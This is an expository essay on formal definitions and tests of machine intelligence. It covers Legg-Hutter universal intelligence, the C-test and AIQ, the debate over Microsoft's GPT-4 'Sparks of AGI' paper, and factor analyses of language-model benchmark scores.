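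Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that choosing the right language can produce almost any ranking. They imagined an environment where an agent that opens with the move AIXI would make gets no reward from then on, while an agent that opens with any other move gets the maximum forever. In a language that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent with a different opening scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any computable strategy, including doing nothing, some language puts it as close as you like to the top score.

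AIXI relies on a language to decide what to expect, and a bad choice can make it perform very badly. Leike and Hutter constructed a language that makes AIXI expect zero reward forever if it departs from a fixed routine. As long as it expects more than a small threshold of reward from the routine, AIXI never tries anything else, so it never learns that its expectation was wrong. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The conclusion carries some weight because Hutter helped invent the measure.

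These languages are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding them. Markus Müller tried to identify natural languages by how easily they simulate one another, but showed that his method has no solution. Requiring short translators to and from a standard language just moves the problem to the choice of standard, and may not exclude much. With a threshold of 0.001, the language that leads AIXI to expect bad outcomes can run programs from the original language with about 10 extra bits. Whoever uses the formula therefore has to choose a language, and in effect decide which environments matter most. Once a person makes that choice, Legg and Hutter's claim that their measure is "in no way anthropocentric" no longer holds.

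### No exact scores and no human threshold

No program can compute K in general. Showing that a program is the shortest one that gives a result means ruling out every shorter program, but some of those may run forever, and no general method can tell which will stop. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a practical test, and compared intelligence to randomness. A random sequence has no pattern, but statisticians can check only for particular patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore thought it better to keep the strict definition and improve the checks.

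This is a good defense of the formula as a definition, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a given system is as intelligent as a person, because nobody knows a person's score. Legg and Hutter suspected that a human's score might not be very high compared with those of some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory information.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still use the score to describe a continuum of intelligence in their Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They set no threshold on it for AGI, which they define separately as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They also caution against comparing a finished language model directly with AIXI, because AIXI is a learning algorithm. A fair comparison would be between AIXI and the model's architecture and training procedure,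 or between the finished model and an AIXI that had seen the same training data.

### Rewards and Occam's razor

The formula assumes that the agent has a reward to pursue. Legg and Hutter granted that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without any goal, but thought its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They also conceded that rewards do not really come from the environment. The pain of touching a hot stove, for example, comes from inside the person. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system, but they put the reward in the environment for convenience. They did not want to give the agent control of the reward, because the perfect agent could then award itself the maximum.

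A task's weight in the formula also doesn't depend on what the task rewards. A program that rewards a pointless sequence of button presses counts as much as an equally short one that describes a useful task. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance across all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI systems meant to be useful in ours. One could restrict the sum to tasks of human interest, but a strict restriction would invalidate many of the theory's guarantees about AIXI.

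The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the formula's weights. They welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but know of no serious basis for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. People also disagree about what simplicity is. Computer scientists have good arguments for preferring simple hypotheses in machine learning, but these concern how much computation is needed and how well predictions carry over to new data, and don't require the truth to be simple.

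Legg and Hutter could answer that the weights express what counts as intelligent, whatever the world is like. In their example, a questioner points to $10 notes one at a time and hands each one over if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A dim player who says no survives by luck. The example explains why one lucky success should not count for much, but not why an agent well suited to a complicated world should score lower than one suited to a simple world.

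Dropping the weights would be worse. Without weights, decision theorists can still discard any option that another matches in every possible situation and beats in at least one. In the worked example this rules out neither agent, because the specialist does better in A and the generalist does better in B and C. Leike and Hutter proved that the same happens with every pair of agents when all computable environments are included, because for any agent there are environments that reward its choices and penalize departures from them. Dominitz and Manski avoid this by having the decision maker specify the possible situations in advance, which is sensible for a particular decision but does not produce a universal measure of intelligence.

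### Attempts at a usable test

The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, predates the formula and is based on similar principles. People or programs taking the test continue series of letters. Its measure of difficulty is Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike K, is computable. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g, because it interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g) has a complexity of 12. The test excludes series with rival answers of similar complexity, such as a, b, b, c, c, which could continue with either c or d. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism was that test-takers only observe patterns and never act on an environment.

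Legg and Veness built an interactive test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so the sampling itself gives them the greater weight that the formula requires. They discarded programs that ran too long and ran each of the others a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. In long trials the agents ranked in the expected order, from random action through simple learning algorithms to a practical approximation of AIXI. The result is encouraging but limited, because they tried only one language, with minor variations, and didn't test people.

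In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a more ambitious test, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, for agents of any kind and any speed. An examiner could stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which would improve the longer the test ran. But Legg and Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm, on a simplified prototype. The prototype's environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and they suspected that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

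*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) treats the result as a shortcoming of the test, which failed to reflect the supposed difference in intelligence. That may be right, but Legg and Hutter had warned that people might not score especially well. If researchers reject every test on which a simple algorithm ties with people, they are judging the tests by a ranking they already believed in.

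*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) updates the C-test by replacing the minimal computer with a language model. The programs are now descriptions in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A description counts as simple if the model assigns its words a high probability and needs little computation to produce the series from it. Across twelve language models, performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. A model with 14 billion parameters was enough to certify questions that the strongest of the twelve could not solve. The measure still depends on a language, and Hernández-Orallo deliberately chose one full of human knowledge. This makes the difficulty ratings more relevant to people but gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure independent of any culture. The test also requires only the next items in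 a series, so it still leaves out the acting and exploring that Legg and Hutter thought a test of intelligence needed.

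## GPT-4 tested against the 1994 definition

Legg and Hutter dropped the seven abilities in the 1994 definition and judged agents by how well they achieved goals. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft Research used those abilities to organize tests of GPT-4. They concluded in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

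The researchers worked for Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so their employer had a large stake in the product they were judging. The paper reached a wider public in May, when the *New York Times* wrote about it (Axios, *Where AI evolves from here*, 2023). The *Khaleej Times* reprinted that article, which describes many of the tests.

### How Bubeck's team argued

The team spent several months with an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. This version worked only with text, and OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation. In one early puzzle, the team asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top of them, which would give the next object a flat surface. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said he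 was very skeptical at first and then felt frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear".

To turn such impressions into an argument, Bubeck and colleagues used the 1994 definition, which they attributed to a "consensus group". In a passage that the business site Leaders reproduces, they inferred from it that intelligence "is not limited to a specific domain or task". They tested GPT-4 on topics that roughly covered the seven abilities and judged it close to human level in areas as different as mathematics, medicine, law and psychology, and often far ahead of earlier models such as ChatGPT. They called it an early AGI because it combined this breadth with near-human performance. The news site The Decoder quotes their bolder claim that GPT-4's intelligence "signals a true paradigm shift" in computer science and beyond.

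Bubeck and colleagues also wrote that GPT-4 was not perfect, did not come close to doing everything a person can do, and need not have any motivation or goals of its own. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023) says these caveats contradict the phrase "strikingly close to human-level performance" in the abstract. But both can be true, because a system may come close to people on the tasks tested and still fail at many others. The argument therefore depends heavily on how the team chose the tasks.

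### The seven abilities in the tests

Bubeck and colleagues used programming and mathematics to test reasoning and abstract thinking. They used games and software tools to test planning, problem solving and, "to some extent", learning quickly and learning from experience. The egg puzzle fits under problem solving. Tests that combined distant subjects are the most relevant to comprehending complex ideas, and The Register (2023) quotes the team as saying that GPT-4 "can manipulate complex concepts".

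| Ability | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, think abstractly | Programming, mathematics | Wrote and repaired programs; skipped a step in at least one proof |
| Solve problems | Stacking objects, using tools | Gave a plausible way to stack the objects; misused tools that worked in unusual ways |
| Plan | Arithmetic without written steps, poems with constraints | The main weakness |
| Comprehend complex ideas | Combining distant subjects and styles | Fluent, but with no fixed rule for scoring |
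| Learn quickly | Tools and games explained in the prompt | Mixed |
| Learn from experience | Exploring the rooms of a text adventure | Drew a map of them, but carried nothing over to later conversations |

In one of the programming tests, GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a unicorn. The researchers then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to change the program so that the picture was a unicorn again, and it put a horn back. The second request is more informative, because a memorized program would not be enough to meet it.

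The mathematical answers were harder to grade. One problem involved a function g and, for each number x, a matching number y for which g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. For the case where g(x) is greater than x², GPT-4 wrote that g(y) must be less than y², because otherwise g(x) + g(y) would exceed 2xy, but it did not explain why. Since (x − y)² is never negative, x² + y² is at least 2xy. So if g(x) is greater than x² and g(y) is at least y², their sum must exceed 2xy. Bubeck and colleagues called the proof correct, and this step is valid. But a reader can't tell from the text alone whether GPT-4 left out something obvious or reached the right contradiction without a reason for it.

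In the tool tests, the researchers told GPT-4 that it could call functions to run a search, do a calculation or pick out one character from a piece of text. It used them when they were useful, although telling it about the tools was a strong hint to use them. In another test the functions worked in reverse, and GPT-4 called them as if they worked normally. This counts against quick learning, since the task required it to adjust to something new.

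The team also tested how well GPT-4 could work out what people in a story think and feel. This skill isn't one of the seven abilities listed in the definition, but the phrase "among other things" allows for others.

### The weakness in planning

Bubeck and colleagues devoted a section of the paper to GPT-4's lack of planning. GPT-4 did badly on problems like 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 when it had to answer at once. When the researchers asked it to write down the intermediate steps first, it got every problem right when the numbers were between 1 and 40, and 90 percent right when they were between 1 and 200.

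"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" attributes the failures to the way language models produce text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. The paper's term for this, "lack of planning", may be too broad. Most people could not do the sum in their heads either, and GPT-4 mainly seems to have lacked space to write out its working before it answered.

A poem with a constraint is a better test of planning. GPT-4 had to write one whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order. It began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense with its words reversed. A person would choose the first line with the last one in mind. The cause of the failure is still uncertain. GPT-4 also made mistakes with the reversed functions, so it may have had trouble with reversal as well as with looking ahead.

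These results no longer reflect what the best models can do. Newer models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and as of late 2026 the strongest ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Objections to the evidence

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied the day after the paper appeared, calling it a press release "masquerading as science". He thought that hallucinations (fluent false statements), unreliability and poor planning were as unsolved as before. His main complaint was that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or training data, so outsiders could not check whether the data included the test questions or similar ones. There were already reports of such overlap. Marcus also passed on a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data,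 which could make a new question unreliable for later tests.

Outsiders could not rerun the tests on the same system either. Microsoft said the public version of GPT-4 was less powerful than the one its researchers had used, so a failure to reproduce a result would have proved little.

The possible overlap with training data matters more for some tests than for others. Bubeck asked early on for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof is ancient and appears in many textbooks, so only the rhyme was new. Another request was for a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife in support of an electron's campaign for US president. Probably nobody had written that before, but there is no right answer to compare it with. Tests tend not to be both new and easy to score, and the missing horn is among the few examples that are.

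Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, raised the same doubt about planning. GPT-4 planned better than its predecessors, but the improvement could have come from approximate retrieval from a larger body of training text. He saw nothing in the way language models were trained and used that would suggest principled reasoning. That was a fair reason for suspicion in early 2024, but researchers can't settle what a system can do from how it was built. They need to test it on problems they know are new to it.

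Critics also objected to how the team selected and presented its examples. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", and pointed out that the paper's introduction calls its approach subjective and informal. A selected example shows that GPT-4 could do something at least once, but not how often it would succeed. Ece Kamar, who also worked at Microsoft, acknowledged that the impressive behaviors were "not always consistent".

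*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exploratory research, which investigates unfamiliar subjects, from confirmatory research, which tests an existing hypothesis. Microsoft's GPT-4 tests were reasonable exploratory research. But the conclusion of the Microsoft paper reads like the result of a confirmatory study, even though the team had not said beforehand what would count as failure. The computer scientist Talia Ringer, a coauthor of the 2025 paper, had told Wired in 2023 that the Microsoft paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims" (*Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*).

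Melanie Mitchell's warning about the bar exam also applies to GPT-4's proof in verse, which was weaker evidence of other abilities than the same proof from a person would have been.

These objections weaken the claim of near-human performance more than the claim of breadth. *Language and Thought* (2025) defends a modest version of the claim of breadth, that models like GPT-4 regularly make reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the domains in which people reason. It adds that no other kind of AI system has had substantial success at this. It deliberately sets a low standard and accepts that the models have limitations that people do not. Marcus's criticisms are mostly compatible with this modest claim.

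### Moving the definition from people to machines

Better evidence would not have settled whether a definition from a statement about human differences can be used for software. Noah Smith of the University of Washington, quoted by Columbia Engineering, thought the word "intelligence" made it too easy to transfer a notion about humans to machines.

"General" has two meanings here. AI researchers usually mean that a system can handle many kinds of task. Psychologists who call intelligence a general capability usually mean that one capability contributes to performance on all of them. Bubeck and colleagues moved from the second meaning to the first when they inferred that intelligence is not limited to one domain. That inference is valid, but the reverse is not, because a system could handle many domains using many unrelated skills. Such a system would be general in the AI researchers' sense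 without having "a very general mental capability".

Gignac's *Defining Intelligence* describes human intelligence as a construct, a hypothetical entity that researchers infer from behavior rather than observe directly. Someone who applies the 1994 definition to GPT-4 can therefore argue that inferring intelligence from its behavior is legitimate in principle. The practical problem is that psychologists have spent a century learning which behaviors support the inference in people. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that anyone who gives the same tests to a machine has to redo that work, and they doubt that it succeeded even for people.

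The seven abilities are also much more uneven in a machine than in most people. A person who could write a rhyming proof about primes would be unlikely to open a poem with a line that made its ending impossible. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the habit of ranking all minds on a single scale, with "narrow" AI below humans and AGI at about their level. The 1994 definition doesn't require such a scale, but it doesn't help in judging a system that is ahead of most people on one ability and behind them on another.

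The phrase "among other things" in the definition makes any verdict provisional. Bubeck and colleagues could add tests of understanding people, but a critic could also add familiarity with the physical world, which some researchers consider essential to general intelligence and which GPT-4 lacked. Passing all seven tests would not prove that a system was intelligent, since the list is incomplete, and failing one would not necessarily prove that it wasn't, since the definition says only that intelligence "involves" these abilities.

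The definition also doesn't set a threshold. Marcus asked whether a calculator, Siri or Eliza (a simple chatbot from the 1960s) could also count as an early and incomplete AGI. The breadth of GPT-4's performance is a good reason to treat it differently from a calculator, but how much breadth is enough remains a matter of judgment. Bubeck and colleagues used human performance as their standard, which isn't part of the definition. *The General Intelligence of Robots*, a blog essay critical of their paper, asks which year's humans a machine should match, given that raw scores on intelligence tests have risen over the decades. This is a serious problem for assigning a machine an IQ, but it matters less for a list of abilities, because whether a program is correct doesn't depend on how well people score that year.

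The hardest of the seven abilities to apply is learning from experience. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When people use the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed. GPT-4 could use what it had read earlier in a conversation, which is how it mapped the text adventure, but the next conversation started afresh. Whether this counts depends on what the signers meant by experience:

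- If it includes training, GPT-4 learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but so did any other language model of its size, and the finished system had stopped learning.
- If it means adapting within a task, GPT-4 could do so to some extent.
- If it means that today's events change how the system behaves next month, GPT-4 could not do it without retraining.

The last reading is closest to what people ordinarily mean by learning from experience. Bubeck and colleagues in effect conceded the point by naming long-term memory and continual learning among the things a more general system would need. *A Definition of AGI* later identified long-term memory storage as a critical deficit in models of the GPT-4 and GPT-5 era. Still, a person with severe amnesia may reason well in a conversation and forget it an hour later, and few people would say such a person has no intelligence.

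The definition is therefore a usable checklist for deciding what to test, but two careful readers could accept every result in the paper and still disagree about whether GPT-4 met it.

### The dispute over the source

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the paper on their podcast on April 7, 2023. The episode notes, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (Hanna and Bender, 2023), link to the 1997 reprint of Gottfredson's statement as the paper's source for "intelligence". In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, Bender and Hanna (2025) write that they told Bubeck what else the statement contained, and that his team soon removed both the citation and the definition from the paper.

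They object first to the statement the definition came from, because they regard its claims about race and IQ as justifications for racism. In their later podcast, Bender suggested that the Microsoft team had taken the definition without reading the second page.

The usual reply is that a definition can be sound regardless of who wrote it or what else they believed. There is good evidence for this in the fact that the American Psychological Association's task force and Nisbett and colleagues both disagreed with parts of the statement but described intelligence using most or all of the same abilities. Someone who had never heard of the statement could easily list reasoning, planning and learning as parts of intelligence.

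This reply defends the list, but not the authority that Bubeck and colleagues claimed for it by citing a "consensus group". Readers accepted that description, and Leaders even told its readers that a group of psychologists had produced a definition of AGI. Nobody signed the definition separately from the rest of the statement, so anyone who cites the signatures as support for the definition is also citing them as support for the claims on race. Citing the list on its own merits avoids this problem, but then the number of signatures is irrelevant.

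The statement's second claim, that IQ tests measure intelligence "so defined" and measure it well, makes the separation harder. If Bubeck and colleagues had accepted that claim, a standard IQ test would have been the natural way to examine GPT-4. They designed their own tasks instead, so in practice they used the first claim without the second. Researchers can do this, but the evidence that a single capability lies behind the seven abilities comes largely from the tests. Without the tests, the list of abilities is still sensible, but most of the reason for treating them as one capability is lost.

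A better source would not satisfy Bender and Hanna. In their 2025 podcast they said that quantifying intelligence and ranking people by it is a eugenicist project, even when the people involved don't hold eugenicist views. This is a much broader claim, and the case of the 1994 statement can't establish it on its own. Listing abilities does not rank people, and testing whether software can plan need not do so either. The objection has more force against a single scale that scores both machines and humans, because such a scale also ranks the humans.

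In a related argument, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace much of the motivation for building AGI to the eugenics tradition, in a paper summarized in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* replies that the label ascribes the worst views of anyone in the group to everyone in it. The origins of the goal may explain why people pursue it, but they aren't evidence about whether GPT-4 could plan.

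### Intelligence as a term of praise

Even a definition with a spotless history would involve choices about what to value. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues class intelligence among what philosophers call "thick" concepts, because the word "intelligent" praises as well as describes. Health is another such concept. Two doctors can agree about everything a patient's body does and disagree about whether the patient is healthy, because they have different ideas of what a body should be able to do.

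In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while acknowledging that the models were weak at arithmetic and at keeping to the facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the two never explained why these weaknesses mattered less than strengths such as translation. Marcus, by contrast, treats logic and arithmetic as necessary for AGI. Further tests could measure how well a model does arithmetic, but they wouldn't settle this disagreement about how much arithmetic should count.

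The 1994 list leaves out physical skill and the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Bubeck and colleagues followed it on the second point when they said that GPT-4 could represent progress toward AGI without having goals of its own. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence could instead include the ability to question a goal, which would favor very different machines. They ask only that researchers be open about their choices of what to include, and don't regard making such choices as a flaw.

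Ringer worried that the praise in calling systems highly intelligent encourages people to trust them even when they are deeply flawed. Reporting the share of programs GPT-4 wrote correctly would have given users a better idea of when to rely on it.

### Later starting points

Some later researchers have approached the question without relying on the 1994 definition. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of researchers, started from a list begun by Legg and Hutter, which by then had 72 definitions, including the 1994 one. It took from the list the ideas that intelligence belongs to an agent in an environment and involves adapting to new situations, then added criteria from recent AI research.

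*A Definition of AGI* relies on a theory of human abilities partly named after John Carroll, one of the 52 signers of the 1994 statement. Hanna and Bender have raised the same objection to that source.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that "intelligence" is too unstable a concept to be a basis for evaluating models, and proposes assessing generality instead. But generality also needs defining. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues identify eight notions of it in machine learning, including handling a variety of tasks and succeeding on data that the model did not see in training. In 2023, GPT-4 could clearly handle a variety of tasks, but people outside OpenAI could not tell how well it did on unseen data because they had no access to its training data.

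## Looking for a general factor in the scores of language models

Since 2023, several research groups have looked for generality in the psychologists' sense by checking whether language models that do well on one test also do well on others. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) as a test.

### Intelligence as success at something new

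The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai explained the reasoning behind this work in 2024. They objected that the 1994 definition essentially lists seven abilities as examples, when psychologists have identified far more. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal, using perception and cognition in a person or computational algorithms in an AI system. To measure this, they replace the goal with a novel standardized task, which has the same procedure for every test-taker and answers that experts agree are right or wrong.

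Novelty matters most in this definition. Legg and Hutter gave an agent credit for reaching goals whether or not it had met them before. Gignac and Szodorai give credit only for new goals, because they distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is what someone has learned in a particular area through teaching or practice, and from expertise, which is exceptional skill after long practice. Their example is two college students who practiced repeating back strings of digits. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits, but after about 250 hours of practice the students managed 68 and 82. Other research, however, found that training people on digits did not improve even their memory for letters.

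In Raven's matrices, a well-regarded reasoning test, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece. People who retake the 36-question advanced version get about two more questions right each time, mainly because they know the format and have better strategies. AI developers often give their systems similar practice. They have trained systems specifically on puzzles of this type, and found the 60 questions in the standard version too few to train on. Test questions may also end up in language models' training text by accident. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was far less evidence of intelligence.

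This is a fair judgment of a program trained to solve matrices, but it is harder to apply to language models because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, as Marcus complained about GPT-4. The novelty requirement also fits some human tests badly. Gignac and Szodorai count vocabulary tests as tests of intelligence, although people can only define words they have already learned. Replying that people pick up words in passing, without studying for the test, would not distinguish them from language models, which pick up most of their words that way too.

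Newer results also make the verdict less certain. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, mentions that the best models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which uses new problems each year. The models could have learned from past contests, but so could the human contestants, and few people would attribute a student's gold medal to practice alone.

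### AGI as a correlation

Gignac and Szodorai also propose redefining AGI as the variance that AI systems' scores share across a wide range of tasks. They object to using the term for human-level AI because the general factor in people appears at every level of ability, and researchers have also found one in dogs, deer and orangutans.

The factor, like *g*, exists only in differences among test-takers, so under their definition a group of weak models could display AGI but a single model could not, however capable it was. The definition therefore can't settle whether a particular system can do what people can do, which is what most people want to know when they ask about AGI. The correlations may still reveal something about how models' abilities are related.

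### Scores from 591 models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac, is the largest published study of this kind in a psychology journal. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slight variations on one another, so the researchers removed models with nearly the same scores, and then models of the same size with similar names, which left 591.

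They used 12 tests, which covered mathematics, law and ethics, health, history passages and common sense. One common-sense question describes a woman with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and asks for the most plausible continuation. (She gets the dog wet, and it runs away again.)

Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. Ilić and Gignac suggest two reasons why the pattern was stronger in models:

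- The tests were long and reliable, so there was less random error to dilute the correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.
- The tests were less varied than a full IQ test, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. The verbal parts of a standard IQ test correlate with one another at 0.55 to 0.60 in people, which is closer to the figure for models.

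The details of the factor structure are less certain than the correlations. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, in line with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading model of human mental abilities. But their planned analysis gave impossible results, including negative variances. After exploring the data, they settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Because they chose this structure to fit these scores, it still needs testing on new data.

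Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor. The correlation between a model's score and its number of parameters was 0.54, so size was associated with about 29 percent of the variance in scores. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" because they couldn't tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. Correlations can't distinguish the two, since a model trained heavily on the material in all 12 tests would do well on all of them.

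### The rise and fall of G

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor changes as the technology does. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, from GPT-2 to models like Claude Opus 4.5. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and nobody tests old models on new benchmarks. His main analysis therefore used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

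For each group of models, he calculated the share of the variance that the first principal component explained. With five unrelated benchmarks and many models, that share would be close to 20 percent.

| Models included | Number | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |
| All, adjusted for release date | 19 | 77% |

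Krakauer attributes the fall from 92 to 77 percent to a change in how companies built models. Until early 2024 they mostly used the same method, training bigger models on more data, so scores on all benchmarks rose together. Then they began to specialize, for example in programming or in long chains of reasoning.

That may be right, but seven models per period is very few, and one or two unusual models could account for much of the drop. Average benchmark scores also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. When most models score close to the maximum, the differences between them are small and chance errors matter more. This would weaken the correlations even without any specialization.

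Krakauer also reports a share of 64 percent for the period from September 2024 on, using four benchmarks. This is much weaker evidence because it comes from only four models. In his simulations with eight models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores produced a share of about 61 percent or more one time in twenty, and a share that high is more likely with fewer models. He acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor in any period.

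The "fall" in the title is not a fall in ability. Models were improving on all five benchmarks while the general factor weakened.

### Why the scores might correlate

Language models' scores on different tests may correlate simply because newer models are better at everything. Suppose four old models score either 10 or 30 on a law test and either 10 or 30 on a mathematics test, with one model for each combination. Four newer models follow the same pattern with scores of 70 and 90. Within each group, the correlation between law and mathematics scores is zero, but across all eight models it is 0.9.

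Krakauer dealt with this by subtracting from each score what a straight-line trend would predict for the model's release date. The first component's share dropped from 90 to 77 percent, and all the correlations stayed positive, so the release date explains only part of the pattern.

Kearns offers another possible explanation, arguing that general factors in language models' scores are often a proxy for the models' size. Psychologists don't face this problem because people have no comparable design setting. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some error. It fitted a large set of leaderboard results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

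In the study of 591 models, the number of parameters left about 70 percent of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance may reflect the amount of training data, since a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less. Ilić and Gignac did not have the amount of training data for enough models to include it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that the benchmarks may collectively measure the combination of size and data, which is roughly the computing power used in training.

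The factor could still be real, because extra computing power could well make a model more capable in general, just as some feature of the brain might do for people. But anyone who calls the factor "intelligence" needs evidence that it reflects more than how much the developer spent.

A further complication is that many models on public leaderboards are adapted from a few originals, as Sühr and colleagues point out. If one original was good at everything and another was bad at everything, comparing hundreds of their descendants would repeat the comparison between those two. Removing models with similar names helps only partly, since developers can give descendants of the same model different names.

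*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, described two explanations that would predict much the same scores. In a "deep" world, performance on every task depends on a single ability, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI found that the first component captured about half of the variance in its benchmark data. A weaker second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because they were good at operating software but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and this apparently had not improved everything else.

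The benchmarks may also just overlap in what they measure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. It treats this both as evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### A strong factor in narrow systems

None of these explanations shows how broad any one model is. Chess programs tested on openings, tactics and endgames would probably show a strong general factor, because the better programs would be better at all three, but they could still only play chess. A hundred identical copies of a system that could do every human job would show no general factor, because there would be no differences in their scores to correlate.

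The ADeLe Team, an AI evaluation group that includes Hernández-Orallo, points out that factor analysis won't find an ability that nearly all the models in a sample have, or nearly all lack, because it contributes almost nothing to the differences among them. The models could all lack memory between conversations, for instance, without any effect on the factor. The team also thinks that studies disagree about the number of factors because of changing samples and limited sets of tests. In 2023, for example, Burnell and colleagues found three factors with 29 models, and Ilić found one with 1,232.

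### Whether a test measures the same thing in people and models

Comparing a model with people also requires measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in both groups. Sühr and colleagues give the formal condition:

**F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)**

Here X is the test score, ξ is the underlying ability, y is a particular level of that ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. The condition holds if test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to.

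Suppose a person's score on a test is 20 plus 10 times their ability, ignoring random error. Suppose also that a language model's score is 70 plus 5 times its ability, because it has seen many similar questions in training. A score of 80 then means an ability of 6 in a person but only 2 in a model, so equal scores don't show that the two are equally able.

The clearest evidence that invariance can fail comes from personality tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) concluded that such tests did not measure the same traits in models as in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reported that some models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism,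 racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in practical tasks, and were sometimes negatively correlated with it.

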